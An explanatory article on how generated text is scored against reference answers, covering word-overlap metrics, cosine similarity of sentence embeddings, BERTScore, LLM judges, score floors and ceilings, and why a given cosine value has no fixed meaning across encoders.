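# Scoring generated text against reference answers: what cosine similarity, BERTScore and LLM judges measure and miss

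## How generated text is scored against a reference answer

Reference-based evaluation measures the quality of text written by a language model by comparing it with a text that people have already accepted as correct. The model responds to a question, which may also be an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. The generated text is called the candidate, and the accepted text is called the reference, or gold answer. A metric takes the candidate and the reference, sometimes with the question as well, and returns a number. Researchers usually average that number over hundreds or thousands of questions and report the average as the quality of the system that wrote the candidates.

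Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess the generated text, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. That year, LLM judges overtook human evaluation, which 43% of papers used.

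### Counting shared words

Automatic scores began as a substitute for human labour. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out that human evaluation of translations could take months and could not be reused, and they proposed counting words as a quick, cheap alternative. The strictest score is exact match, which is 1 if the candidate and reference are identical after some tidying and 0 otherwise. BLEU also gives credit for partial matches. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A very short candidate could score well by including only words likely to match, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is below the reference's length r. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced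 similar counts for summaries, with the emphasis on how much of the reference the candidate covers. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed.

These counts can score a sentence with a different meaning above a correct paraphrase, as an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows. The reference is "people like foreign cars", and the two candidates are "people like visiting places abroad" and "consumers prefer imported cars". Only the second means the same as the reference, but it shares just one of its four words, "cars", with it. The first shares two of its five words and the pair "people like", so it scores higher on single words, word pairs and ROUGE-L. Exact match gives both candidates zero. It can also fail on smaller differences, such as "2.00" and "2$", an example from *BERT-as-a-Judge*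 (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) that an evaluator should treat as the same answer.

Metrics that count matching words are still common. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to older datasets, which typically supply one reference per question, and partly to convenience, since these metrics are fast to compute and always give the same result. *References Matter* (2025) reports that 79% of recent summarisation papers used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

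### Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings

The alternative to comparing words is to compare vectors, meaning lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to text. An encoder model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then produces one vector for each token, and that vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". To get a single vector for the whole text, the sentence embedding, the evaluator has to pool the token vectors. The commonest way is to average them. For n token vectors x₁ to xₙ, *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) writes this mean as:

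μ = (1/n) · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Other models use the vector of one particular token. Models that process text in one direction only usually use the last token's vector (last-token pooling), because only that token carries information from the entire input. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that the resulting vector depends too heavily on the text near the end of the input. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which presents a small embedding model, compared several kinds of pooling and got the best results from a plain average of the token vectors.

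With one vector u for the reference and one vector v for the candidate, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). In an invented example, each vector has two entries instead of the usual hundreds. The reference's token vectors are (2, 5) and (4, 3), with mean (3, 4), and the candidate's are (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3). Both means have length 5, and the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.

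This method averages each text's token vectors before comparing the texts, so the score reflects only the averages, not the individual words. Any other candidate whose token vectors had the mean (4, 3) would also have scored 0.96. In a long passage, one token contributes only a small part of the mean, which helps explain why a single "not" can leave the score almost unchanged.

Much also depends on how the encoder was trained. Much of current practice goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which built on BERT, a 2018 encoder that had set records at comparing two sentences when it processed both together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way took about 65 hours, while encoding each sentence once and comparing the vectors took about five seconds. But averaging BERT's output vectors to represent each sentence worked badly. Over seven datasets of human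 similarity ratings for sentence pairs, the cosines had an average rank correlation of 54.8 (out of 100) with the ratings. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, reached 61.3. Reimers and Gurevych then trained the encoder further on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the correlation rose to 74.9 for the smaller version of their model.

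The cosine formula was the same in all three cases, but the encoder placed the sentences in a different geometry each time. A reported cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the encoder. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) adds that pooling, choice of layer and normalisation also affect the score.

### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues kept the token vectors and dropped the pooling. BERTScore compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate by cosine similarity, and then lets each token keep only its best match in the other text. For k reference tokens r₁ to rₖ and m candidate tokens c₁ to cₘ:

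Recall = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Precision = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Recall measures how well the candidate covers the reference, and precision measures how well the reference supports the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose the reference has three tokens and the candidate two, with these invented cosines:

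| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Recall is the mean of the right-hand column, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767. Precision is the mean of the bottom row, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. F1 is 0.806.

The matching is greedy, meaning that each token is paired with its most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired. Here reference tokens 2 and 3 both match candidate token 2. Reference token 3 has no good match, which lowers recall but not precision, and this is why precision is higher for this short candidate. A candidate can therefore get high precision by leaving things out. If this one contained only token 1, with the same vector, precision would rise to 0.9 and recall would fall to 0.6.

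BERTScore produces precision, recall and F1, and a paper's result can depend on which one it reports. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on twelve photo-captioning systems and compared the scores with the share of each system's captions that people found at least as good as human ones. Recall correlated with that share at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. In translation, each of the three measures sometimes performed best and F1 was reliable throughout, so they recommended F1 overall. The caption result is a reason to look at recall separately wherever omissions matter.

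BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Each token gets the weight −log(share of references that contain it), so a name or a technical term counts for more than "the". Suppose the three reference tokens above had weights 1, 1 and 4. Recall would then be (0.9 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.6)/6 = 0.683, lower than before because the rare token has the worst match. On the captions, the weighting raised the correlation of recall with human judgment from 0.888 to 0.917. In translation it helped only sometimes, and only a little, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

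When a question has several references, BERTScore scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest result. It also has a rescaled version, because the raw scores fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge scores text using a prompt instead of a formula. The evaluator writes the prompt, inserts the texts, and records the model's output as the score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a typical prompt. It assigns the model the role of an expert evaluator and defines a candidate as correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference with respect to the question, regardless of the reasoning before it. The model must use only the information given, not outside knowledge. The question, the reference and the candidate follow, each between its own markers. The last lines restrict the output to true or false.

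The prompt includes the question because whether two answers match can depend on it. "In 1912" and "the year the ship sank" may be the same answer to one question and different answers to another. The same paper tested the effect of removing the question, using a small trained classifier instead of a generative judge. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on answers drawn from a passage. It stayed at 93.9% on mathematics, where a final number can be compared without knowing the question.

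Other prompts call for a rating. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate answers to Reddit questions from 1 to 5 for relevancy and, separately, for faithfulness. The relevancy prompt contained only the question and the answer. The faithfulness prompt also contained up to 50 of the replies that people had posted, and the models rated how well the answer reflected them. Only the faithfulness rating is reference-based in the sense used here. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" covers both kinds of rating, so it can hide this difference. In the summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter*, 66% of the uses of such judges involved no reference.

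When a judge marks each candidate correct or incorrect, the average is easy to interpret. If 70 of 100 candidates are marked correct, the score is 70%, and the remaining question is whether the judge was right. An average rating of 3.5 out of 5 can't be interpreted this way until someone defines what a 3 and a 4 mean. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge worked examples for a scale from 1 to 10, which runs from work that is only on a related topic to text equivalent in meaning to the reference.

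Converting a rating into a verdict requires a cut-off, which can make the verdicts very inaccurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested JudgeLM, a family of models trained for evaluation that rate from 1 to 10, and counted any score above 5 as "correct". On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the largest JudgeLM model then agreed with the correct labels 44.3% of the time. Qwen-3 14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size, reached 99.0% with the true-or-false prompt. The cut-off can't explain the whole gap, because the models differ as well as the output format, but GSM8K answers are very easy to judge because each problem has one correct number.

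### One number, three questions

People read a score of any of these kinds as an answer to at least three questions. Is the candidate about the same thing as the reference? Does it say the same thing? And is it right? The answers can come apart, as they do in this invented case, where the question is at what temperature water boils at sea level:

| Reference | Candidate | Same subject | Same claim | Right |
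|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at 100 °C" | "It boils at 212 °F" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Water boils at 100 °C" | "Water boils at 50 °C" | yes | no | no |
| "Water boils at 10 °C" (a misprint) | "Water boils at 100 °C" | yes | no | yes |
| "Water boils at 10 °C" (a misprint) | "Water boils at 10 °C" | yes | yes | no |

Sentence embeddings are best at detecting shared subject matter, and sometimes they are trained only for that. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych trained their encoder to place sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article close together. One pair, from the article on the broadcaster Alice Arnold, combined a sentence about joining a radio drama company in 1988 with one about gaining media attention in 2012. For an encoder trained this way, closeness indicates that two sentences share a topic, but they may state quite different facts.

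It is harder to measure whether two texts make the same claim. The same paper used a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, in which people had rated pairs from 0 ("different topic") to 5 ("completely equivalent"). To count as similar, two arguments had to make similar claims and give similar reasons. Cosines from an encoder trained on all three topics had a rank correlation of 74.1 with the ratings, nearly as good as the 74.8 of a BERT model that processed both arguments together. When the test topic was missing from the training data, the correlation dropped to 50.7 for the encoder, which compresses each argument into a vector before the two are compared, and to 57.2 for the BERT model.

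BERTScore's token matching only partly distinguishes sentences that use the same words in a different order. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs built by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, reached 0.527. BERTScore F1 did clearly better at 0.685, but still scored the false paraphrase higher almost one time in three.

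None of the three methods checks the candidate against real-world facts. Cosine similarity and BERTScore compare only the two texts. A judge model has knowledge of its own, but the prompt described above forbids its use, so "correct" means "equivalent to the reference". This is a reasonable stand-in when the reference is sound, but it can still produce false positives (wrong answers marked correct) and false negatives (correct answers marked wrong).

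Few papers state what quality their metrics are meant to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators review 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers. Depending on the annotator, 21% to 36% of the mentions included this information, and only 6% of the papers gave it for every metric they used.

### Floor and ceiling

Whether an average score of 0.35 is poor depends on the scores that bad text and good text would get on the same data, both of which can be measured.

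The floor is the score that unrelated or mismatched text receives on the same data with the same metric. Krishnappa and colleagues obtain it by pairing each question's human replies with the model's answer to a different question and recomputing the metric. Shuffling the answers this way keeps their lengths and style the same, so any drop in the score comes from breaking the link in content. Evaluators can set a more demanding floor by using text on a different question from the same field. Such text usually shares more vocabulary with the reference than randomly chosen text does, so scoring above it is stronger evidence of a match in content.

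The ceiling is the score that text known to be fully correct receives, for instance a paraphrase of the reference. It can be far below the top of the scale, because metrics penalise differences in wording that do not matter. Another person's answer to the same question provides a related comparison. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, reports how similar human reviews of papers are to one another alongside the machines' scores. For summaries, *References Matter* scored each human-written summary against the other human summaries of the same text, and the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. A system that scored 27 there would be level with the human writers, although the score looks low on a 100-point scale. The two comparisons are not interchangeable, because a paraphrase keeps all of the reference's content, whereas a second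 person may reasonably choose to say something else.

With both ends measured, a score has a position between them:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.70 (again invented), a score of 0.35 lies 30% of the way up. This means that, by this metric and on this data, the candidate is closer to mismatched text than to a correct paraphrase, not that 30% of it is right.

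Fixed cut-offs skip this step. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026), a study of advice for open-source software projects, acknowledges that no threshold is universally accepted, but takes from earlier work the rule that a BERTScore above 0.6 indicates "very good performance". On the raw scale, even unrelated sentences would pass. Krishnappa and colleagues put the raw F1 of random pairs of English texts at about 0.84 with RoBERTa-large, the encoder that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English.

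## Why a cosine value has no fixed meaning: the Netflix analysis

A fixed cut-off works only if the same score means the same thing everywhere. For cosine similarity, this can fail even when no text is involved. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, all at Netflix, studied models of the kind that recommend films to users. They proved that one standard way of training such a model leaves the cosines between items undetermined, because many different cosines can go with exactly the same predictions.

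### Two training objectives

The training data form a table X with one row per user and one column per item. An entry might record whether the user watched a film. The model, linear matrix factorisation, represents each user and each item as a short vector. Training produces two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns. The rows of B are the item vectors, and the rows of XA are the user vectors. To predict how much a user will like an item, the model takes the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The matrix XABᵀ contains all the predictions.

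Training makes these predictions close to X while a penalty, known as regularisation, keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't fit noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions:

Objective 1: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Objective 2: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Objective 1 penalises the product of the two matrices, while objective 2 penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. One good reason to use objective 1 is that it is equivalent to training with parts of the input randomly deleted. Another is that earlier experiments had found that it predicts unseen data better.

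Now stretch each column of B by some factor and shrink the matching column of A by the same factor. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds the factors for A, the new matrices are AD and BD⁻¹, and their product is

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Objective 1 depends on A and B only through this product, so the fit, the penalty and every prediction stay the same. But the item vectors have changed direction, and the cosines between them have changed too.

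### A worked example

In this example, two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first user's predicted ratings are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the second user's are 2 and 4. The next two rows of the table double one axis of the item vectors and halve the same axis of the user vectors.

| Item vectors | User vectors | Predicted ratings | Cosine between items | Sum of all squared entries |
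|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 4, 2 and 2, 4 | 0 | 24 |
| (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 4, 2 and 2, 4 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| (1, 2), (1, −2) | (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5) | 4, 2 and 2, 4 | −0.6 | 28.5 |

In the second row, the cosine is (4 − 1)/(√5 · √5) = 0.6. In the third, it is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. The three models make identical recommendations, yet the two items are unrelated in one, similar in another and opposed in the third. Under objective 1, no row is better than another. When k equals the number of items, some scaling always sets the cosine between every two different items to zero. Steck and colleagues call this result "bizarre", and the first row is a small example of it.

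Objective 2 does favour one scaling, because its penalty depends on the last column. The smallest possible sum for these predictions is 16, which requires item vectors (√3, 1) and (√3, −1), or a rotation of them that leaves the angle unchanged. Their cosine is 0.5, but this value depends on the penalty. If the training data are the four ratings in the table, Steck and colleagues' solution for objective 2 gives an item cosine of 4/(8 − 2λ) for λ up to 2. The cosine is close to 0.5 when λ is tiny, 0.67 when λ is 1 and 1 when λ is 2. Tuning λ to improve the recommendations therefore also changes the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines of objective 2 are good measures of similarity.

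They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together. Scaling one solution to objective 1 in three plausible ways produced very different maps of item similarity, and objective 2 produced another. They compared the maps by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

### From recommendations to text

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks, which include all text encoders, to have similar or larger problems, because training usually combines several kinds of regularisation that may affect each layer differently. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

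Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is the training, not the cosine. Steck and colleagues had said much the same, and the first remedy they list is to train the model on cosine similarity, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bouhsine usefully adds that dividing each vector by its length after training doesn't help, because the directions already depend on whichever scaling the training happened to reach.

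Bouhsine also claims that keeping the item vectors at length 1 during training is enough to rule out rescaling. The example above contradicts this. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and cosine 0, while (2, 1)/√5 and (2, −1)/√5 have length 1 and cosine 0.6, and the user vectors can again be adjusted to keep the predictions the same. A safer argument applies to encoders whose training loss is a function of the cosines. Rescaling that changes those cosines generally changes the loss too, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely in this way.

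Many text encoders are trained with a cosine objective, but some widely used ones aren't. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen encoders, ten trained with a cosine objective and nine without. The nine include BERT and RoBERTa, which supply the token vectors for BERTScore.

### Frequent words

BERT's cosines are biased by word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word and computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for that word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "avoid" does in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". Words that occurred more often in BERT's training text had lower cosines, both among the pairs with the same meaning and among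 those with different meanings.

Zhou and colleagues then chose a cut-off of 0.8, which best reproduced the experts' labels on the training pairs. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as "same meaning", but only 25% reached the cut-off. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of senses a word has. It also appeared in a second dataset, in which people rated pairs of different words from 1 to 10.

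They explain this by how widely a word's vectors spread. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the smallest ball that contained the vectors of ten occurrences. Frequent words had larger balls (the correlation with log frequency was 0.62), so two uses of a common word tend to lie further apart. A simple correction for frequency raised the share of variation in the human ratings that the cosine could explain only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

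The study concerns single words in a 2018 encoder, so its numbers don't apply to sentence embeddings. It is more relevant to BERTScore, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the effect changes BERTScore.

### Each encoder has its own range

Encoders trained on cosine have a different problem. Their training data consist of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and texts that don't. You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, gives the usual loss for a text u and its partner v:

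loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(u, vᵢ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and the mismatched texts, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss depends on the gaps between cosines, not on their level, because adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the fraction's top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. For example, adding 0.6 to a match at 0.3 and mismatches at 0.2 gives a match at 0.9 and mismatches at 0.8, with the same loss.

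The temperature determines how large a gap is needed. With τ = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 gives the match e² ≈ 7 times the weight of a mismatch. With τ = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so spreading the scores further would reduce the training loss very little. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a developer attributes one encoder's narrow range of scores to this low temperature and adds that it improved the ranking of texts in preliminary experiments.

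Developers of such encoders warn users about this. The Hugging Face page for *E5-large* puts its cosines at around 0.7 to 1.0. BAAI's page for *bge-base-en* (2023) gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 and states that a score above 0.5 does not indicate similar sentences. It recommends that users choose a threshold from their own data or switch to version 1.5. That version has a different distribution of scores, so a given cosine can change meaning after an update.

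In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) measured the differences on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 24.5% of the pairs score at least 0.8. The table shows the results of applying the same cut-off to the cosines of six encoders.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
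|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base (version 1.5) | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoder with the best ranking is e5-base, but its cosine values and those of gte-base are the most misleading at face value. Pairs to which e5-base or gte-base gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.2. For the first three encoders in the table, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average ratings between 0.70 and 0.76.

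Newer encoders also give different cosines for the same pairs of texts. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a collection of matching idioms from different languages, compares the English definitions of 18,785 idiom pairs. The average cosine was 0.67 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.78 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A cut-off of 0.617 kept 61% of the pairs with OpenAI's encoder and 96% with Qwen's. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this, because the gap varied from pair to pair and OpenAI's score was sometimes the higher one. The two encoders still ranked the pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.784.

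Tacheny proposes calibrating each encoder by fitting an increasing curve that converts its cosines into human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, 79% to 86% of those with a calibrated score of at least 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8, depending on the encoder and curve. The curves did not transfer to two datasets where people had rated relatedness under different instructions. The calibrated scores there were too low, and for all-mpnet they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. Calibration therefore needs human ratings of the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

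### Thresholds of 0.96 and 0.20

Two recent benchmarks use very different cosine thresholds. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tested whether research ideas written by a language model anticipated later papers, and counted an idea as a match if its cosine with a paper was at least 0.96. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because cosines for texts about AI all fell between roughly 0.91 and 0.98 with the encoder used, SPECTER2, which was trained on citations between papers. With a threshold of 0.93 or lower, almost every idea matched at least one paper.

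Jiang chose a threshold of 0.96 after trying a range of values, because it separated the two systems well and still left enough matches to analyse. At that threshold, 81% of the ideas from a system that could look up earlier papers found a match, against 42% from a system that couldn't. The first system led at every threshold tested, so the ranking seems reliable, but the size of its lead varied widely. Its average score, which also reflects the impact of the matched papers, was 1.1 times the other system's at a threshold of 0.93 and 3.8 times at 0.965. Good separation between the systems also doesn't establish that an idea and a paper with a similarity of 0.96 describe the same research. Someone would have to read a sample of the matched pairs to check that.

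In *GIScholarBench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.20. They asked chatbots to list papers linked by citation to a given paper on geographic information science, and compared the listed titles with the real ones. They calculated the cosine from TF-IDF vectors instead of sentence-encoder embeddings. These vectors have one entry for each word and, in this case, for each run of three to five characters. An entry is larger if the word or run is frequent in the title and rare in the collection. No entry is negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and titles with no words or character runs in common score exactly 0.

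The 0.20 threshold is thus on a different scale from Jiang's 0.96, but it may still be too lenient. Consider two invented titles, "Mapping urban heat with satellite images" and "Predicting crop yields from satellite images". Each has six words, and they share two, so their cosine is 2/6 = 0.33 if we compare only whole words and weight them equally. TF-IDF would lower this if "satellite" and "images" are common in the field, but different papers on related subjects could plausibly pass. Li and colleagues call their hit counts conservative because real papers outside their collection don't count as hits, but false matches between titles would raise the counts.

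### Reading a bare 0.6

A cosine of 0.6 means that the angle between two vectors is about 53 degrees, but what it implies about the texts depends on how the vectors were produced. Trained encoders don't spread their vectors evenly. If they did, in 768 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, the cosines of unrelated texts would typically lie within about 0.04 of zero, and 0.6 would be remarkable. With the original BGE model, 0.6 is at the bottom of the usual range and suggests that the texts are unrelated. With SPECTER2 on AI papers, it would be far below any value Jiang observed. Between two TF-IDF title vectors, it is three times the threshold for a match.

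We can't call a cosine of 0.6 high or low without knowing which encoder produced it. If the same encoder gives one candidate 0.6 and another 0.5 against the same reference, the first is probably closer in content. To call 0.6 good or bad, we also need a floor and a ceiling score for the same encoder and the same kind of text.

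## Matched and mismatched answers to Reddit questions

In June 2026, Krishnappa and colleagues measured such a floor for BERTScore and cosine similarity on the same data. They scored five language models' answers to Reddit questions, then scored the same answers again after pairing them with the wrong questions. The correctly matched answers had a BERTScore F1 of about 86% and a cosine similarity of about 29%, but cosine similarity was much better evidence that an answer belonged to its question.

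### Questions without a correct answer

The questions come from r/AskReddit, a forum where users answer open questions such as "What is the least stressful job?" with opinions, anecdotes and jokes. The researchers collected 132,728 posts from September 2025, kept the 25,000 with the most comments, and drew 15,000 of those at random. Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters (Falcon3-10B, Granite3.1-Dense-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) then answered each question in under 50 words. All five date from 2024, so they can't have seen the replies in training. The researchers dropped every question on which any model refused to answer or referred to itself as an AI, which left 11,528.

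Every direct reply to a question served as a reference. Half the questions had 14 replies or fewer, but a few very popular ones pulled the average up to 56. A high score means that an answer resembles what people on the forum wrote. The replies aren't gold answers, because nobody can say, for example, which job is the least stressful.

Each question had several reference replies, so the study had to combine several scores into one. It kept the highest BERTScore but averaged the cosine similarities. If an answer scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 against three replies, the maximum is 0.9 and the average is 0.5. Taking the maximum favors an answer that closely matches one person's reply, whereas averaging favors an answer that is fairly close to many of them.

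The floor comes from pairing every question with an answer to a different question. For example, the replies about the best Pop-Tart flavour for a beginner might be compared with "World of Warcraft", Llama's answer to a question about unfinished games. The table gives the range of the five models' average scores for matched answers, and the average over the five models for mismatched ones.

| Metric | Rule for combining replies | Matched answers | Mismatched answers (floor) |
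|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, raw | highest | 85.3–86.6% | 84.3% |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | highest | 19.8–26.6% | 13.8% |
| Cosine, MPNet encoder | average | 28.6–29.2% | 4.7% |

The raw F1 of matched answers is only one to two points above the floor. A score of 86% is therefore weak evidence of close agreement with the replies, because answers to different questions get 84%. The cosine of matched answers is 24 points above its floor and about six times as high.

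The two metrics use different rules for combining replies, but cosine still had the larger gap between matched and mismatched answers when the study computed each metric under the other rule. With the highest score over the replies, the models' average cosines were 56% to 59% for matched answers and 17% to 20% for mismatched ones. With the average over the replies, rescaled F1 was 3% to 8% for matched answers and between −1.5% and 2.6% for mismatched ones. The same answers can have a cosine of 29% or 57% depending on the rule, so a paper that uses several references needs to state which one it used.

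### Baseline rescaling

The middle row of the table uses a correction that Zhang and colleagues built into BERTScore because the raw scores are hard to read. They take b, the average BERTScore of unrelated sentences, and look for a linear function that turns b into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. A linear function has the form pX + q, so the two conditions are pb + q = 0 and p + q = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives p(1 − b) = 1. Hence p = 1/(1 − b) and q = −b/(1 − b), and the function is

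rescaled score = (X − b) / (1 − b)

To estimate b, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and averaged the pairs' scores. The paired sentences shared so few words that their BLEU score was around zero. The paper mentions a million pairs for each language and encoder, but the note accompanying the software, *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* by Zhang, Kishore and Wu, mentions a million sentences, which would make half a million pairs. According to the note, precision, recall and F1 each have their own b, which also depends on which encoder layer supplies the token vectors.

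Krishnappa and colleagues don't state their b, but any row of their results reveals it. Mistral's F1 was 0.8559 before rescaling and 0.2111 after it:

(0.8559 − b) / (1 − b) = 0.2111

0.8559 − b = 0.2111 − 0.2111b

0.6448 = 0.7889b

b ≈ 0.817

They took the token vectors from layer 12 of RoBERTa-large. The example in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* uses layer 17 of the same encoder, and rescaling lowers the score for a set of translations from 0.9311 to 0.5758. The same calculation gives b ≈ 0.838. Rescaling therefore requires a baseline that matches the layer as well as the encoder and language.

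Rescaling changes no ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides every result by the same positive number. With b = 0.817, it makes all differences about 5.5 times as large, so Qwen's lead over Granite in F1 grows from 1.25 points to 6.84. The variation from one question to the next grows by the same factor, so matched and mismatched scores overlap exactly as much as before. Rescaled scores are easier to read but contain no extra information. Because the size of a gap depends on the scale, comparing gaps in points can't show which metric better separates matched from mismatched answers.

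The mismatched answers average 13.8%, although rescaling should put unrelated text at 0, because the Reddit study compares each answer with all the replies to a question and keeps the best score. Among many replies, there is often one that happens to resemble even an answer about something else. The baseline b, by contrast, comes from comparing one random sentence with one other. Averaging over the replies instead of keeping the best score lowered the mismatched answers' average to about 0.1%. Krishnappa and colleagues' figure of about 0.84 for unrelated English text also fits the best-of-many comparison, since their own numbers imply 0.817 for single random pairs.

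Adding a reply can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a question with 200 replies will tend to have a higher floor than one with five. Because the standard baseline doesn't account for this, evaluators who use several references have to measure the floor on their own data, even if they report rescaled scores.

### Validity and discriminative power

Researchers use metrics to separate matched answers from mismatched ones and to tell which of two systems is better. Krishnappa and colleagues call a metric's ability to do the first validity and its ability to do the second discriminative power. They measure both with Cohen's d, a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, which makes metrics with different scales comparable.

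*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes a version of d for paired scores, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose matched answers beat mismatched ones by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three questions. The average difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so d is 2. Differences of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 have the same average, but d is only 0.67 because the advantage is less consistent.

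A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and recommends a more concrete interpretation, the probability that one score is higher than the other. If the paired differences follow a bell curve, a d of 2 means that the first score is higher on about 98% of questions. A d of 0.8 corresponds to 79%, 0.63 to 74% and 0.1 to 54%.

Statistical significance would help little here. The usual test statistic for paired scores is d multiplied by the square root of the number of questions. With 11,528 questions, even a d of 0.05 gives 5.4, far above the usual threshold of about 2, although one side would score higher on only 52% of questions.

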